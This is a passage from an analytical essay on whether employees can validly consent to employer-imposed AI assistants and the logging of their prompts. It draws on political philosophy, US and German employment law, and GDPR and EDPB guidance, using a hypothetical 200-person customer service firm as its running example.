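New employees may also accept a job before they have seen all the rules. Cetty's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'* cites a survey of 11,505 Americans about non-compete clauses, which stop people from working for a rival after they leave. More than 30 per cent of those with such a clause first heard of it after accepting the job, and 26 per cent of that group said they would have reconsidered had they known earlier. An employer can likewise first present an AI policy during the first week's training.

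### What an employee promises

Even if Farid took the job freely, it is not obvious what he agreed to. Owens (2026) asks in *Authority and Agreement* what kind of agreement could give a boss the right to issue orders. He defines an order as a declaration that puts someone under a new duty simply because a person with authority made it.

An owner can keep people away from its property or set conditions on their use of it, as a host can keep guests out of a bedroom. But a host cannot order a guest around like a servant. So the firm's ownership of the software lets it say how Farid may use the assistant, but its power to make him use it must come from something else.

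Owens considers several explanations. A person can take on duties just by choosing to be somewhere, as someone who attends a funeral ought to dress formally, but this does not give a porter at the door the authority to create new duties. Consent does not create a duty to obey either, because it only releases other people from their duties. An ordinary promise does create a duty, but a builder who promises to renovate a house has not promised to obey the owner, and can refuse an instruction that goes beyond the contract.

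Owens concludes that employees make a special kind of promise, which he calls the acceptance of agency. They promise to follow the employer's instructions within the job, and the employer takes over responsibility for what they do under those instructions. If a firm orders a manager to dismiss someone who may not deserve it, the firm is responsible for the dismissal and the manager for how tactfully she breaks the news.

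Owens does not discuss AI, but his account implies that if the firm orders Farid to work from the assistant's drafts, it must answer for a misleading draft, although he remains responsible for checking with reasonable care. A firm that sets a pace too fast for checking and then blames him for the errors claims authority without accepting the responsibility that comes with it. Yale does not protect workers whom an AI answer misleads, which on Owens's account weakens any claim that they have a duty to use the tool.

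His distinction between promising and consenting also limits what taking the job can cover. Farid's promise to follow instructions may well extend to using the assistant, because that is something he does. But the firm keeps the named log of his prompts, tunes a model on his chats and copies his voice. If any of these would wrong Farid without his consent, the firm needs that consent, and his promise to follow instructions does not give it. The firm can fairly reply that anyone who takes a job expects managers to look at the work. That expectation covers reading his replies to customers, and perhaps some logging, but not copying his voice.

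Owens accepts that an employee's duty to obey has limits. A driver need not obey an order to go at twice the legal speed, and an employer has no say over its employees' marriages. Within the job, however, employees must follow even foolish orders, because a firm could not function if everybody followed their own judgement. Farid therefore can't refuse the assistant merely because he writes better replies than it does. The firm must choose its tools for reasons related to how it functions. A manager who imposed the assistant as a favour to a friend who sells it would wrong the staff, but they might still have to use it.

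Owens treats punishment separately from the right to give orders. Even if an employer may order someone to wear a tie, enforcing the order might do so much harm that the employer should let the matter drop. Similarly, Coinbase's engineers may have had a duty to start using the coding assistants, but the company may still have been wrong to fire people for not starting within a week.

### When pay is the only reason

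The legal philosopher John Gardner worried about people thinking of a job as nothing more than a contract. In a 2019 review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Aditi Bagchi reports his argument that pay then becomes the only reason to obey. As long as the employer pays, it may ask for anything, and nobody needs to consider whether it uses its authority well. The purpose of the task and the worker's wish to put her talents to good use no longer count.

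Gardner was criticising a way of thinking and did not recommend any particular change in the law, but his criticism closely fits the argument for compulsory AI. Farid may be good at calming angry customers and value that part of his work, and the assistant may make him worse at it. In the four premises, such facts can count only under the word "reasonable", which employers usually leave out when they say that staff agreed by signing.

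In *Can Contract Emancipate?*, Dagan and Heller agree with Gardner and other critics about the usual theories of contract, but not about contract itself. They argue that the law should enforce contracts because contracts help people plan and shape their own lives, and that this reason also limits which contracts it should enforce. In their view, a contract must not give an employer unlimited control over a worker, must let the worker change course later, and must respect both parties. They point out that courts already refuse to make people keep working for an employer, even if they promised to, and check whether non-compete clauses are reasonable.

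On this view, the agreement Farid signed in 2015 could not give the firm control over everything he might later become. This limit is hard to apply to software, and Dagan and Heller admit they have no formula for when control becomes excessive. Requiring a worker to start from a machine's draft hardly threatens their power to shape their life, but training a replacement on their work and then enforcing a clause that keeps them out of the trade might.

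### A contract signed in 2015

Farid agreed to follow instructions in general, but he could not have agreed to this one, because the assistant did not exist yet. Defenders of the firm answer that employment always works like this. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because constant bargaining is costly. A business that had to negotiate a new deal whenever a machine broke down or a colleague fell ill would spend its time negotiating, so it hires people who agree to go where a manager sends them. González-Ricoy, in *Little Republics*, adds that a contract listing every task would remove the reason for having a firm. Davidov notes that courts read a broad power to manage into employment contracts even when the parties wrote nothing about it.

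This is a good answer to the view that each new tool needs fresh consent. The firm has presumably replaced its telephone system and customer database since 2015, and few people would say it needed 200 signatures each time. But the need for open contracts does not show how open they should be. Anderson accepts that somebody must be able to redeploy workers when things go wrong, but she denies that this gives a boss the right to give any order that isn't criminal.

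González-Ricoy would leave employers with what economists call residual authority, the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. He rejects proposals to list in advance everything an employer may ask, because nobody could foresee it all and courts would struggle to enforce it. He would instead limit employers' authority by protecting basic liberties, requiring fair procedures, and giving workers ways to be heard. These limits would give Farid notice of the assistant and someone to appeal to if he were denied a promotion because of his usage score, but not a veto over the assistant.

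Mike Munger, a critic of Anderson, proposes that employers spell out the limits of their control before hiring. Workers could then accept or decline, and any rule added later would amount to fraud. Cetty agrees that this would help with things like pay and hours. But he draws on the legal scholar Julia Tomassetti to argue that nobody can fix the pace and intensity of work in advance, because an hourly worker sells an indefinite amount of work for a definite wage.

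AI tools make this gap in the contract more important. Suppose Farid has been serving eight customers an hour, and the firm now expects twelve because the assistant writes the first draft. His pay, hours, job title and contract stay the same, but he now has to serve four more customers an hour and correct the assistant's drafts. If his general promise to obey covers this, it covers almost any increase in work that the firm can attribute to new software.

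It is fairer to compare each demand with the job he took. Working from a draft is a new way of answering customers, much like using a new database. Spending all day correcting replies the machine sends is arguably a different job. Handing over his old chats to train a model is not part of doing his job, since he finished that work long ago.

### What the law lets employers order

American law makes little use of this distinction. Under employment at will, the default rule, a firm can usually dismiss Farid for refusing to use the assistant without showing that he ever agreed to use it. It can also sometimes treat his staying in the job as agreement to new terms. Cetty describes how the software company Epic Systems emailed its employees an agreement that required them to take pay claims to private arbitration individually instead of going to court. Anyone who continued to work there would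 "be deemed to have accepted" the agreement. The Supreme Court upheld such agreements in 2018. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in dissent that employees had to accept the terms or give up their jobs.

The case was about arbitration, so it does not settle what employees accept when a firm brings in AI. But it shows that a court may require little to find an agreement. Cetty doubts that such an agreement is meaningful consent.

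An employer's power to dismiss employees is not the same as a right to command them. Owens points out that under employment at will, a boss may be able to fire someone for marrying the wrong person, but the employee did not breach any duty by marrying. Similarly, a lawful dismissal for refusing to use AI does not show that the employee had a duty to use it.

German law comes closer to the second premise. Section 106 of the Trade Regulation Act (*Gewerbeordnung*) lets an employer decide the content, place and time of work at its reasonable discretion, within the limits of the contract, statutes and any collective or works agreement. A change that goes beyond the contract needs the employee's agreement. Without it, the employer can dismiss the employee and offer the job back on new terms. Where the Protection Against Dismissal Act applies, the employee may accept those terms provisionally and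 ask a labour court whether the change is justified. Under these rules, Farid probably could not refuse the drafting tool, but he could contest a move to full-time correction while keeping a job.

Some employees also have personal grounds, not specific to AI, for refusing an instruction. Section 106 requires German employers to take disabilities into account. In the United States, an employee whose screen reader cannot handle the assistant could ask under the Americans with Disabilities Act to do the task another way. American safety rules protect people who refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, when there is no time to correct the danger otherwise. Those rules would seldom cover refusing to use a chatbot, but they might cover a warehouse worker who refuses to work near a faulty autonomous truck.

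The closest comparison for religious objections is *EEOC v. Consol Energy*, in which a West Virginia coal miner refused to clock in with a hand scanner because he connected it with the Mark of the Beast in the Book of Revelation. The company had let two workers with injured hands type in a number instead, but it refused him the same arrangement, and he retired. A jury sided with him, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 2017. The company lost partly because it clearly had another way to record his hours. An employer that can easily switch off an AI tool for one person would have similar trouble justifying a refusal to do so for a sincere religious objector. Carla could not use this route because her objection to a manager reading her prompts is not religious.

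### The freedom to leave

Defenders of the firm can still say that employees are free to leave. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that a boss has no more authority over an employee than a customer has over a grocer. The customer can shop elsewhere, and the employee can "fire" the boss by quitting.

González-Ricoy replies that an employee who quits removes only himself, while the boss keeps her position. Anderson compares the argument to saying that Franco was not a dictator because Spaniards could emigrate.

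González-Ricoy concedes that leaving a firm is usually easier than leaving a country, but he doubts that this matters as much as people think. He imagines two equally ruthless dictators, one of whom lets people leave. That dictator is somewhat less objectionable, but he still needs checks on his power. People can move out of a town fairly easily too, but that doesn't free its mayor from accountability to residents. Free entry and exit may be enough for a boxing match, which is soon over, but not when someone gives orders all day, for years, about matters that affect other people's basic interests.

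This argument is about the checks an employer's power needs. It does not show that employment contracts are void, and González-Ricoy says the costs of leaving do not necessarily make them void. A defender of the firm can therefore accept his argument and still insist that Farid agreed. But if the argument is right, Farid's agreement does not settle whether the firm may use its power as it likes.

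Anderson's book *Private Government* (2017), which likened American workplaces to communist dictatorships, drew several replies that rely on the freedom to quit. Cetty collects them for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns against unequal power at work. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that few employers dominate their local labour market, and that firms have reason to offer freedom at work because it costs them less than higher wages. The political theorist Jacob Levy compares firms to churches and marriages, in which free people accept restrictions they would never accept from a state. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan sees nothing wrong with an unequal relationship if people enter it by consent and can leave.

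Cetty answers Cowen that an employer can have power over its workers even in a town with many employers, because finding an equivalent job takes time and money. In the survey on non-compete clauses, 18 per cent of respondents were working under one. Cetty also answers Levy that most people cannot live without a job, though they can live without a church or a book club. These points are about American workers in general, and they apply much more to Daniel, whose visa depends on his job, than to Eve, who has savings and two other offers. Flanigan herself favours a basic income, so that people can afford to quit. That is a large concession, since it suggests that the freedom to leave justifies much less for workers without one.

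We can also roughly test Cowen's argument. If he is right, some firms should attract staff by offering AI tools without named logs, and Farid could move to one of them. If every employer in his trade keeps such logs, changing jobs would only change who logs his prompts.

Even where leaving is easy, it is odd to treat staying as consent. Consent, as Owens defines it, communicates the intention to permit something. When Farid came to work on Tuesday as he had on Monday, he communicated nothing new. The firm might announce, as Epic did, that it will treat attendance as agreement, but people cannot usually decide by announcement what someone else's behaviour means. Suppose a neighbour writes that unless you move house by Friday, he will assume you have agreed to let him park on your lawn. Staying does not mean you agree, because you had every right to stay. A restaurant, by contrast, may set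 the terms on which people dine there, so someone who reads a notice about a charge for opening customers' own wine and then brings a bottle has accepted the charge.

Whether the firm is more like the neighbour or the restaurant depends on whether Farid has a claim to keep his job on its existing terms. So we have to know what the firm has a right to impose before we can tell whether he consents by staying. The moral baseline raised the same difficulty for threats.

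People on both sides of politics are inconsistent about whether carrying on amounts to consent. Cetty observes that libertarians often deny that people consent to a state's laws merely by complying with them, yet find consent when employees carry on working. The libertarian blogger who invented Sally makes the opposite complaint about people who think that workers are coerced into their jobs but that voters consent to the political system. Both complaints are fair, so carrying on under a state or in a job is weak evidence of consent to it.

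### Cooperation that managers cultivate

Sociologists also use "consent" to describe workers going along with how their work is organized, which employers can easily confuse with permission. In the mid-1970s Michael Burawoy worked as a machine operator in a Chicago-area engine factory, and in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) he asked why the workers there worked as hard as they did. Operators earned a bonus for producing more than a set quota, and they had turned this into a game called "making out", which made the shift pass faster and won them their colleagues' respect. Shop-floor managers often tolerated the tricks that kept the game going. Burawoy argued that by playing, the operators came to accept the rules of the game and stopped questioning the arrangement behind it, so managers seldom had to threaten anyone.

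His account explains why people cooperate. It does not show that they have given their employer permission for anything, and he did not mean it to. An operator could play the game well for years and still think the bonus system unfair. Conversely, Farid could sign a form allowing the firm to keep his prompts and then use the assistant as little as possible.

Suppose the firm starts publishing a weekly ranking of who uses the assistant most. Ben, who clicked without reading the terms, is bored and competitive, and by the end of the month he is near the top. Managers could take his rising score as proof that he accepts the system, and in Burawoy's sense he does. But he still hasn't read the terms, and he might well object if he learned that a manager could read everything he typed.

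## Why do European data protection authorities discount employee consent?

If the firm with 200 customer service workers were in the European Union, it could not cite Ben's rising usage score as his agreement to the log. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires any organisation that handles personal data to have one of six legal bases. One is consent, and another lets an employer use the data it needs to carry out the employment contract, such as bank details for paying wages, without asking permission. For 25 years, the authorities that enforce data protection law have told employers that consent is usually the wrong basis to choose.

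Data protection rules cover information about identifiable people. At the firm, this includes the log of prompts under each employee's name, the usage score, the chats that might be used to train a model and any copy of an employee's voice. Whether the firm may tell Farid to start from the assistant's drafts is mainly a question for employment law.

### What the GDPR means by consent

Article 4(11) of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of a person's wishes, made by a statement or other clear action. Article 7 adds that the organisation must be able to show that the person consented, and that a request for consent in a document covering other matters must stand out clearly from them and use plain language.

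Under Recital 43, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, consent should not count where there is a "clear imbalance" between the person and the organisation (GDPR.eu, *Recital 43 Freely given consent*). The recital gives a public authority as its example and does not mention employers. Recital 155 even provides for member states to make rules on when employers may rely on consent, so EU legislators did not abolish employee consent. The authorities discount it because they think the imbalance between employer and employee nearly always prevents employees from answering freely.

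### From dependence to unlawful use of data

European data protection authorities reason that employees depend on their employer, so they fear that refusing a request will harm them, or face a real risk that it will. Their consent is therefore not freely given, which makes it invalid, and an organisation with no other legal basis is using their data unlawfully.

European data protection authorities discounted employee consent long before the GDPR. Until 2018 they gave joint advice through the Article 29 Working Party. In its *Opinion 8/2001 on the processing of personal data in the employment context* (2001), they wrote: "If it is not possible for the worker to refuse it is not consent." They considered consent invalid wherever refusing carried a real or potential disadvantage.

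The Working Party reasoned in the same way about job applicants. An applicant who refuses may lose the opportunity, so their consent is not freely given, and this is even clearer when all employers set the same condition. If consent were invalid only when refusing left people worse off than they are now, staff would be protected but applicants would not, because they don't yet have the job.

In its 2001 opinion, the Working Party also called it misleading to ask employees for consent when their answer makes no difference. Every employer has to keep some data, such as payroll records, and will keep them even if an employee refuses.

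By the time of the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* (2017), monitoring had become cheaper and harder to notice. The authorities now thought it highly probable that refusing would disadvantage employees, especially when an employer tracks their behaviour over time, as the firm's usage log does. They also ruled out consent by inaction, so employees do not consent by leaving a device's default settings unchanged or by working on a computer on which their employer has installed monitoring software. By this standard, people whose shifts or appraisals depend on a program they never see have not consented to its use of their data.

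The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party in 2018, kept this position in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). Under paragraph 13, consent is invalid if people have no real choice, feel compelled to agree, or will suffer negative consequences if they refuse. In paragraph 21, the EDPB states that employees are unlikely to be able to refuse "without experiencing the fear or real risk of detrimental effects", and gives workplace cameras and assessment forms as examples. It concludes that consent "cannot and should not" be the legal basis for most data use at work.

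Either fear or a real risk of punishment for refusing is enough to invalidate an employee's consent. Even a manager who would never punish a refusal may get invalid consent, because the employee can't be sure of that.

Paragraph 22 allows an exception where employees will face no adverse consequences, whichever answer they give. In the EDPB's example, a film crew will be filming in part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there whether they consent to appearing in the background. Those who refuse get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building until filming ends. The request is harmless because the filming is short and unrelated to anyone's job performance.

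Paragraph 24 sets a stricter standard, under which consent is not free if there is any element of pressure. Taken literally, this would rule out the film example too, because someone might worry about seeming unsociable for changing desks. The example makes more sense if by "pressure" the EDPB means consequences that an employer can prevent, not every discomfort people feel when refusing.

### What else the firm would have to get right

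Article 7(4) requires authorities to look closely at consent that is a condition of a contract. If the firm needs certain data to carry out the employment contract, the EDPB says that consent is the wrong legal basis, because the basis for contracts already covers the data. If the firm does not need the data but makes the job conditional on consent, the GDPR presumes that the consent was not freely given. The EDPB interprets "necessary" strictly, requiring a direct and objective link to the contract. Carla's bank details meet this test because the firm cannot pay her without them, but a usage score does not, because she can answer customers without one.

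An organisation also cannot excuse its terms by pointing out that people could go elsewhere. The EDPB reasons that people's freedom would then depend on what competitors happened to offer, and that the organisation would have to keep watching the market to know whether its consents were still valid. The EDPB was writing about customers, but its reasons apply equally to staff. Eve's savings and two other job offers make her consent valid on most of the philosophical accounts, but they would not help the firm under the GDPR.

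The firm would need separate consent for each purpose. Keeping prompts to investigate complaints, scoring people for appraisals and training a model are different purposes, and the GDPR presumes that consent is not free if a single button covers them all. To use the chats for something else later, the firm would have to ask again or have another legal basis. Consent also lapses if the data use changes considerably, so consent to the first version of the assistant might not cover a much more capable one. Kyi and colleagues recommended asking again for the same reason.

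The EDPB uses two consumer examples to explain detriment, which is any disadvantage that follows from refusing or withdrawing consent. In the first, an exercise app asks for access to a phone's motion sensor, which it doesn't need. When a user later withdraws her consent, the app works only partly. That is a detriment, so her consent was never valid, and the company must delete the data. In the second, a fashion shop sends personalised discounts to customers who share their preferences. A customer who withdraws consent gets the general discounts again, which the EDPB does not consider a detriment because she has lost only a permissible incentive.

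Telling the two cases apart again requires a baseline. The app user should have had a fully working app all along, whereas the customer had no claim to special discounts. If the firm paid a bonus to employees who accepted the log and everybody else kept their ordinary pay, this might pass as an incentive. If the bonus came from a fixed pot that the firm used to share among all 200, those who refused would be paying for it.

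Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. In an EDPB example, a festival breaks this rule by collecting consent with one click but making customers phone a call centre in office hours to withdraw it. Once an employee withdraws consent, the employer must stop using the data, and delete them unless another legal basis justifies keeping them. Earlier lawful use of the data remains lawful, so withdrawal does little for an employee whose chats have already been used to train a model.

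The employer has to prove that consent was valid. Its log can show who clicked, when, and what the screen said. To show that employees clicked freely, it would need evidence of what happened to those who refused, but no one refused.

Finally, an employer cannot ask for consent and keep another legal basis in reserve. The EDPB says that organisations must choose their basis before collecting data, and may not switch to legitimate interests (the basis for needs that outweigh people's rights) after running into trouble with consent. It would be "fundamentally unfair" to tell people that their consent counts while relying on another basis. Asking 200 people to click "I agree" as a precaution can therefore weaken the firm's legal position.

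### Employers who relied on consent

The Hellenic Data Protection Authority investigated the Greek business services arm of PwC, the accounting and consulting group, after a complaint alleged that the company required employees to consent to its use of their data. According to the authority's *Summary of Hellenic DPA's Decision No 26/2019* (2019), consent was the wrong legal basis because the company used the data to carry out employment contracts, meet legal duties and run its business smoothly, and each of these purposes has its own legal basis.

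The authority's main complaint was that PwC gave staff the impression that it relied on their consent to use their data, when it was relying on a legal basis it had never told them about. The company could not produce internal documents explaining its choice of basis. It had also asked employees to sign a statement that the data it held were relevant and appropriate to their employment, which the authority considered an attempt to pass the company's own burden of proof on to its staff.

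The regulator fined PwC 150,000 euros, about 0.36 per cent of its net turnover of 41.9 million, and gave it three months to bring its data use into line with the law. Ius Laboris (2019), an alliance of employment law firms, put the company's Greek workforce at 490 people and called consent the easiest justification to choose. The decision did not say that PwC had no right to hold its employees' data. PwC could probably have kept much of it lawfully if it had told employees the true legal basis instead of asking for their consent.

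The Greek authority went further than the EDPB. It stated that employee consent cannot be free, without mentioning exceptions, and treated consent as a last resort, available only when no other basis applies. Malta's authority, the IDPC, disagrees that consent is a last resort. Its *Conditions for Valid Consent* says that the GDPR sets no order of preference among the legal bases, though it warns that consent should not be the default.

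Other authorities have fined employers for scanning fingerprints. In 2020 the Dutch authority announced a fine of 725,000 euros for a company that scanned its employees' fingerprints to record attendance. The company could not show that they had consented, and employees had felt obliged to take part. In 2025 the Italian authority fined a secondary school in Tropea 4,000 euros for using fingerprints to check the attendance of its administrative staff. The school argued that the staff had consented, but the authority replied that Italian law did not provide for such a system and that consent could not make up for this, given the inequality between employer and employee.

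Employers may find it harder to justify using fingerprints than chat logs. The GDPR generally forbids using fingerprints to identify people, with only a few exceptions, one of which is explicit consent. If an employer's consent argument fails, it may have no other exception to rely on, whereas it may find another legal basis for parts of a chat log.

### Germany's test for free consent

Under section 26(2) of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, anyone judging whether an employee consented freely must consider the employee's dependence on the employer and the circumstances of the consent. Consent may be free in particular if it brings the employee a legal or economic advantage, or if employer and employee have the same interests. The employee normally has to consent in writing or electronically, and the employer must explain in text the purpose of the data processing and the right to withdraw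 consent.

Bavaria's data protection authority, BayLDA, notes that the legislators also considered the kind of data, the depth of the intrusion and the timing important. Applicants are usually under more pressure before they sign a contract than afterwards, which would count against a firm that put its AI terms into the hiring paperwork. The authority in Lower Saxony, LfD Niedersachsen, takes a position close to the EDPB's. It thinks the hierarchy at work usually rules out free consent, but accepts that neither German law nor the GDPR excludes it altogether.

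A 2023 ruling put section 26's consent test in doubt. During the pandemic, the German state of Hesse had streamed school lessons by video, asking pupils or their parents for consent but not the teachers. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a national rule on employee data cannot stand as a special rule if it merely repeats the GDPR, as the Hessian one did. In June 2026, the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, considered the effect on section 26 in *Datenschutzrechtliche Zulässigkeit von Angaben zum Migrationshintergrund in Auswahlverfahren im öffentlichen Dienst*, a paper about asking applicants for public jobs about their family origins. The service says that one clause of the section's first paragraph fails for the same reason as the Hessian rule. But most legal scholars think that the consent test adds enough to the GDPR to remain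 valid, and the service agrees. A few writers doubt whether the test's rules on form make data use transparent enough.

So the test still applied in June 2026, but it may change. A draft employee data act with new rules on consent became known in October 2024. The Lobbyregister's *Reform des Beschäftigtendatenschutzes* (2024), an entry by the insurer Allianz, still listed the reform at the end of June 2026. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes* records another change to the Federal Data Protection Act on 3 July and proposes more, so employers should check the current wording.

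German courts have also been more willing than the EDPB to accept that employees consent freely. The research service cites a 2014 Federal Labour Court judgment to support the view that employee consent is free in principle. The case concerned a man who had agreed in writing to appear in his employer's promotional film and wanted it taken down after he left. The court held that his consent had not expired with his job and that he needed a plausible reason to withdraw it. The GDPR, which did not yet apply, lets people withdraw consent without giving a reason.

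The research service's own example shows that an advantage for one person can disadvantage another. The service thinks applicants could freely disclose their family origins, because the information would be used only to choose between equally qualified candidates and so could only help them. But if disclosure helps one candidate win a tie, a rival who keeps the same information private may lose the job for that reason. Employees often compete in appraisals too, so the same problem can arise there.

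### The 200 clicks

The firm's screen does badly under the GDPR, even if we assume that it describes the data and their uses accurately.

| Requirement | What the firm did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A clear action | Employees clicked a button | Met |
| Information, including the right to withdraw | The screen set out the terms but offered no way back | Not met |
| Separate consent for separate purposes | One button covered everything | Not met |
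| No detriment for refusing | Refusers could not use a tool that counts in their appraisal | Not met |
| No tie to the job beyond what the contract needs | Staff had to accept the log and score to do their work | Presumed not free |
| Proof | The firm recorded each click | Proves the click, but not that it was free |

The German test gives the same result. The staff depend on the firm, the log records their work all day, and the score serves the firm's interest in adoption, which few of them share. The assistant may give employees an advantage by saving them effort, but that advantage comes from its drafts, which the firm could provide without the log.

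Even Ana's consent is invalid under the EDPB's test, although the philosophical accounts accept it because the penalty did not influence her. The EDPB looks at what would have happened if she had refused, and she would have suffered the same consequences as Carla. The philosophical accounts describe what Ana did more fairly. But the firm cannot see her reasons, and if it could rely on the consent of everyone who seemed keen, employees would have a good reason to pretend to be.

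### Changing the facts until consent is valid

Besides splitting the button, the firm would have to offer people who decline the log the same assistant, with drafts of the same quality. It would also have to take usage out of everyone's appraisals, because a missing score is easy to hold against someone whose colleagues have one.

A manager with a target for the share of the team that accepts logging has a reason to raise the matter with an employee who hasn't accepted it. For consent to be free, the firm would have to drop such targets and, ideally, keep managers from seeing who declined. It would also have to give employees time to think and let them withdraw consent with a click.

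Suppose the firm does all this, and 140 people accept the log while 60 decline. The firm now has a reasonable case that the 140 consented, because 60 refusals without any consequence are better evidence that people were free to choose than 200 acceptances would be. The firm may still be able to order all 200 to use the assistant, but it can't require anyone to accept the log, so little is left of the mandate as far as the data are concerned. Its usage score has also lost its purpose, because it covers only volunteers and no longer affects anyone's appraisal.

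Under this rule, an employer can use consent for AI only if it is willing to accept a refusal. Volunteers could test a new feature, or let the telephone line use their voices for extra pay while everybody else keeps their usual shifts. A firm that needs data from all 200 employees should instead find a legal basis that does not depend on their consent, and tell them what it is.

### Too much protection or too little?

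Some people will find the rule paternalistic because it seems to disregard the consent of competent adults. Ana might want a named log to see how her prompts have improved, and it is hard to explain to her why her signature doesn't count.

Ana can still have her log under the rule, but the firm cannot rely on her consent while refusing would put her at a disadvantage. The burden falls on the firm, which can remove that disadvantage whenever it likes. The complaint is more convincing against the Greek authority's claim that employee consent cannot be free. Employers ask for many harmless things, such as a photograph for the staff newsletter, and the German test deals with those more sensibly. A cautious employer that reads "exceptional circumstances" in the EDPB's guidelines might also drop an optional service that many of its staff would have liked.

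Critics also complain that the authorities presume employees are under pressure without checking whether they are. Paragraph 21 contains no evidence that employees feel unable to refuse. The European Commission's first draft of the GDPR in 2012 named employment as an example of clear imbalance, but the final text left it out, so critics can argue that the authorities put back what legislators had removed. The Court of Justice was also more careful about another unequal relationship in its 2023 judgment on Meta. It held that a company's dominant position does not in itself prevent users from consenting validly, although it is an important factor and the company must prove that they did.

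The limited evidence mostly supports the authorities. Participants in a very small study by Chowdhary and colleagues doubted that they could turn down an optional app their manager encouraged. Authorities would also find it hard to check for pressure case by case, because there is rarely a record of an employee's fear.

The best defence of the presumption against employee consent is that wrongly accepting consent does more harm than wrongly rejecting it. An employer whose employees' valid consent is rejected can often use another legal basis, or remove any penalty for refusing and ask again. But if an authority accepts forced consent, employees lose control over their data, possibly without anyone checking whether the employer needed it. This defence works as long as the presumption can be rebutted, as the film example shows it can.

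Some labour lawyers complain that the rule protects too little. They argue that the GDPR was designed for people like a customer who decides to install a video-calling program at home. At work, the employer chooses the program, and employment law gives employers wide freedom to introduce new technology. Employers may not pay less than the minimum wage, even if their motives are reasonable and the worker agrees, but personal data seldom get such protection. Employers can mostly use the data if the use is necessary, proportionate and transparent, and nobody checks whether it is until employees complain.

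Defenders of the GDPR can reply that those standards apply even to valid consent. The EDPB says that consent does not make it lawful to collect data that the purpose does not require. The law also sets a few limits that consent cannot lift. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

Even so, the labour lawyers are right that employees don't gain a right to refuse when an authority discounts their consent. PwC's staff got a more honest employer but no such right. If Carla's firm replaces its consent button with a notice citing another legal basis, and that basis holds, she will be no freer to avoid the log. She will at least have a reason she can examine and dispute, whereas before, the firm would have pointed to her own click.

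Even if Carla could choose freely, her choice would protect her only from uses of her own data. If 140 colleagues let the firm train a model on their chats, the model will probably learn to do her job without her chats. For that reason, some labour lawyers want fixed limits on what data employers may collect, payment for the data they use, and a compulsory role for workers' representatives before employers introduce new systems.

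## Can a European employer impose AI without consent?

An employer in the EU can usually order its staff to use an AI tool without their consent, and it can collect some data about their use of it if it has a legal basis other than consent. When data protection authorities discount employee consent, the employer can no longer rely on it as a justification, but employees still cannot veto the tool.

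Suppose the firm with 200 customer service workers replaces its "I agree" button with a notice that staff must use the assistant, that the firm stores every prompt under the user's name, and that usage counts in the yearly appraisal. The firm still has to justify each use of data that the notice describes.

### The other legal bases

The GDPR lists five legal bases besides consent. Two of them, protecting someone's life and carrying out a public task, rarely apply to a private call centre. That leaves the employment contract, legal obligations and legitimate interests.

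The employment contract justifies using data such as the bank details for paying wages, but little else. In its 2023 judgment on Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a use of data has this legal basis only if it is objectively indispensable to something integral to the contract. Under a looser test, a firm could write the log into every contract and rely on the same kind of signature that the authorities refuse to accept as consent.

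A legal obligation has to come from the law, such as the rules on income tax, and not from company policy. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, employers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly, but they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The duty therefore cannot require a score for each person, which greatly weakens any argument that a firm must see who uses the assistant to know whom to train.

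Most monitoring at work therefore depends on legitimate interests. The employer needs a lawful purpose, must show that its method is necessary for that purpose, and must then weigh its interest against its staff's rights. The Article 29 Working Party also wants the employer to choose the least intrusive method and aim it at a specific risk. It suggests limits on where an employer monitors (never in break rooms), what it looks at (no private files) and when (sampling instead of continuous recording).

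The balance between an employer's interests and an employee's can change as technology does. The Working Party cites *Köpke v Germany* (2010), in which an employer secretly filmed an employee and then dismissed her. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the German authorities had struck a fair balance, but added that the same interests might be weighed differently in future as surveillance technology developed.

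In *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Pape notes that the GDPR leaves room for interpretation on whether and when employers may monitor staff in certain ways. The conclusions for the firm are therefore judgements about likely outcomes, and a regulator could disagree with some of them.

### Giving staff the assistant

The firm needs a named account and a record of logins for each employee to run the assistant. It has a good case for processing this data under legitimate interests, since the chats contain customers' data and the firm has to know who can open them. Login records are a mild intrusion, and a shared password would protect customers less.

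An employer needs no legal basis under the GDPR for ordering staff to use an AI assistant, because the order itself does not use personal data. If the assistant runs on their own computers and keeps no record of who typed what, the GDPR gives them almost nothing to object to on their own behalf. But an employer that secretly keeps its staff's prompts breaks the GDPR even if they are free not to use the assistant.

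Safety law, like employment law, limits the order. Pape mentions the EU directive that requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health in every aspect of their work. If the firm raises Farid's target from eight customers an hour to twelve and the pace makes people ill, the firm may breach that directive even if it handles their data perfectly.

### Keeping the prompts

The firm's best reason to log prompts and drafts is to investigate complaints. If a customer complains that someone at the firm gave her the wrong refund deadline, the firm can use the log to check whether the mistake came from the employee or from the assistant's draft. It can't tell from the sent reply alone. The employee may also need the log if a manager blames her for a mistake in the draft.

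That justifies a log, but the one in the notice, which permanently records names and lets line managers browse it, probably fails the necessity test. The firm could serve the purpose just as well by deleting prompts once the usual time for complaints has passed, storing them under a reference number, and letting a few complaint handlers look up the name only when a customer complains. Keeping only times and frequencies instead of the text would not automatically solve the problem, because the Working Party warns that analysing such metadata can be just as invasive.

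The firm also could not set up the log for complaints and later use it for appraisals. The Working Party gives the example of an employer that legitimately installs a system to protect property, then illegitimately uses it to monitor employees' performance and customer-friendliness. The Working Party expects monitoring to make people conform and to discourage them from reporting wrongdoing. At the firm, an employee who knows her manager can read her prompts might also stop asking the assistant things she feels she should already know, and customers would then get worse answers.

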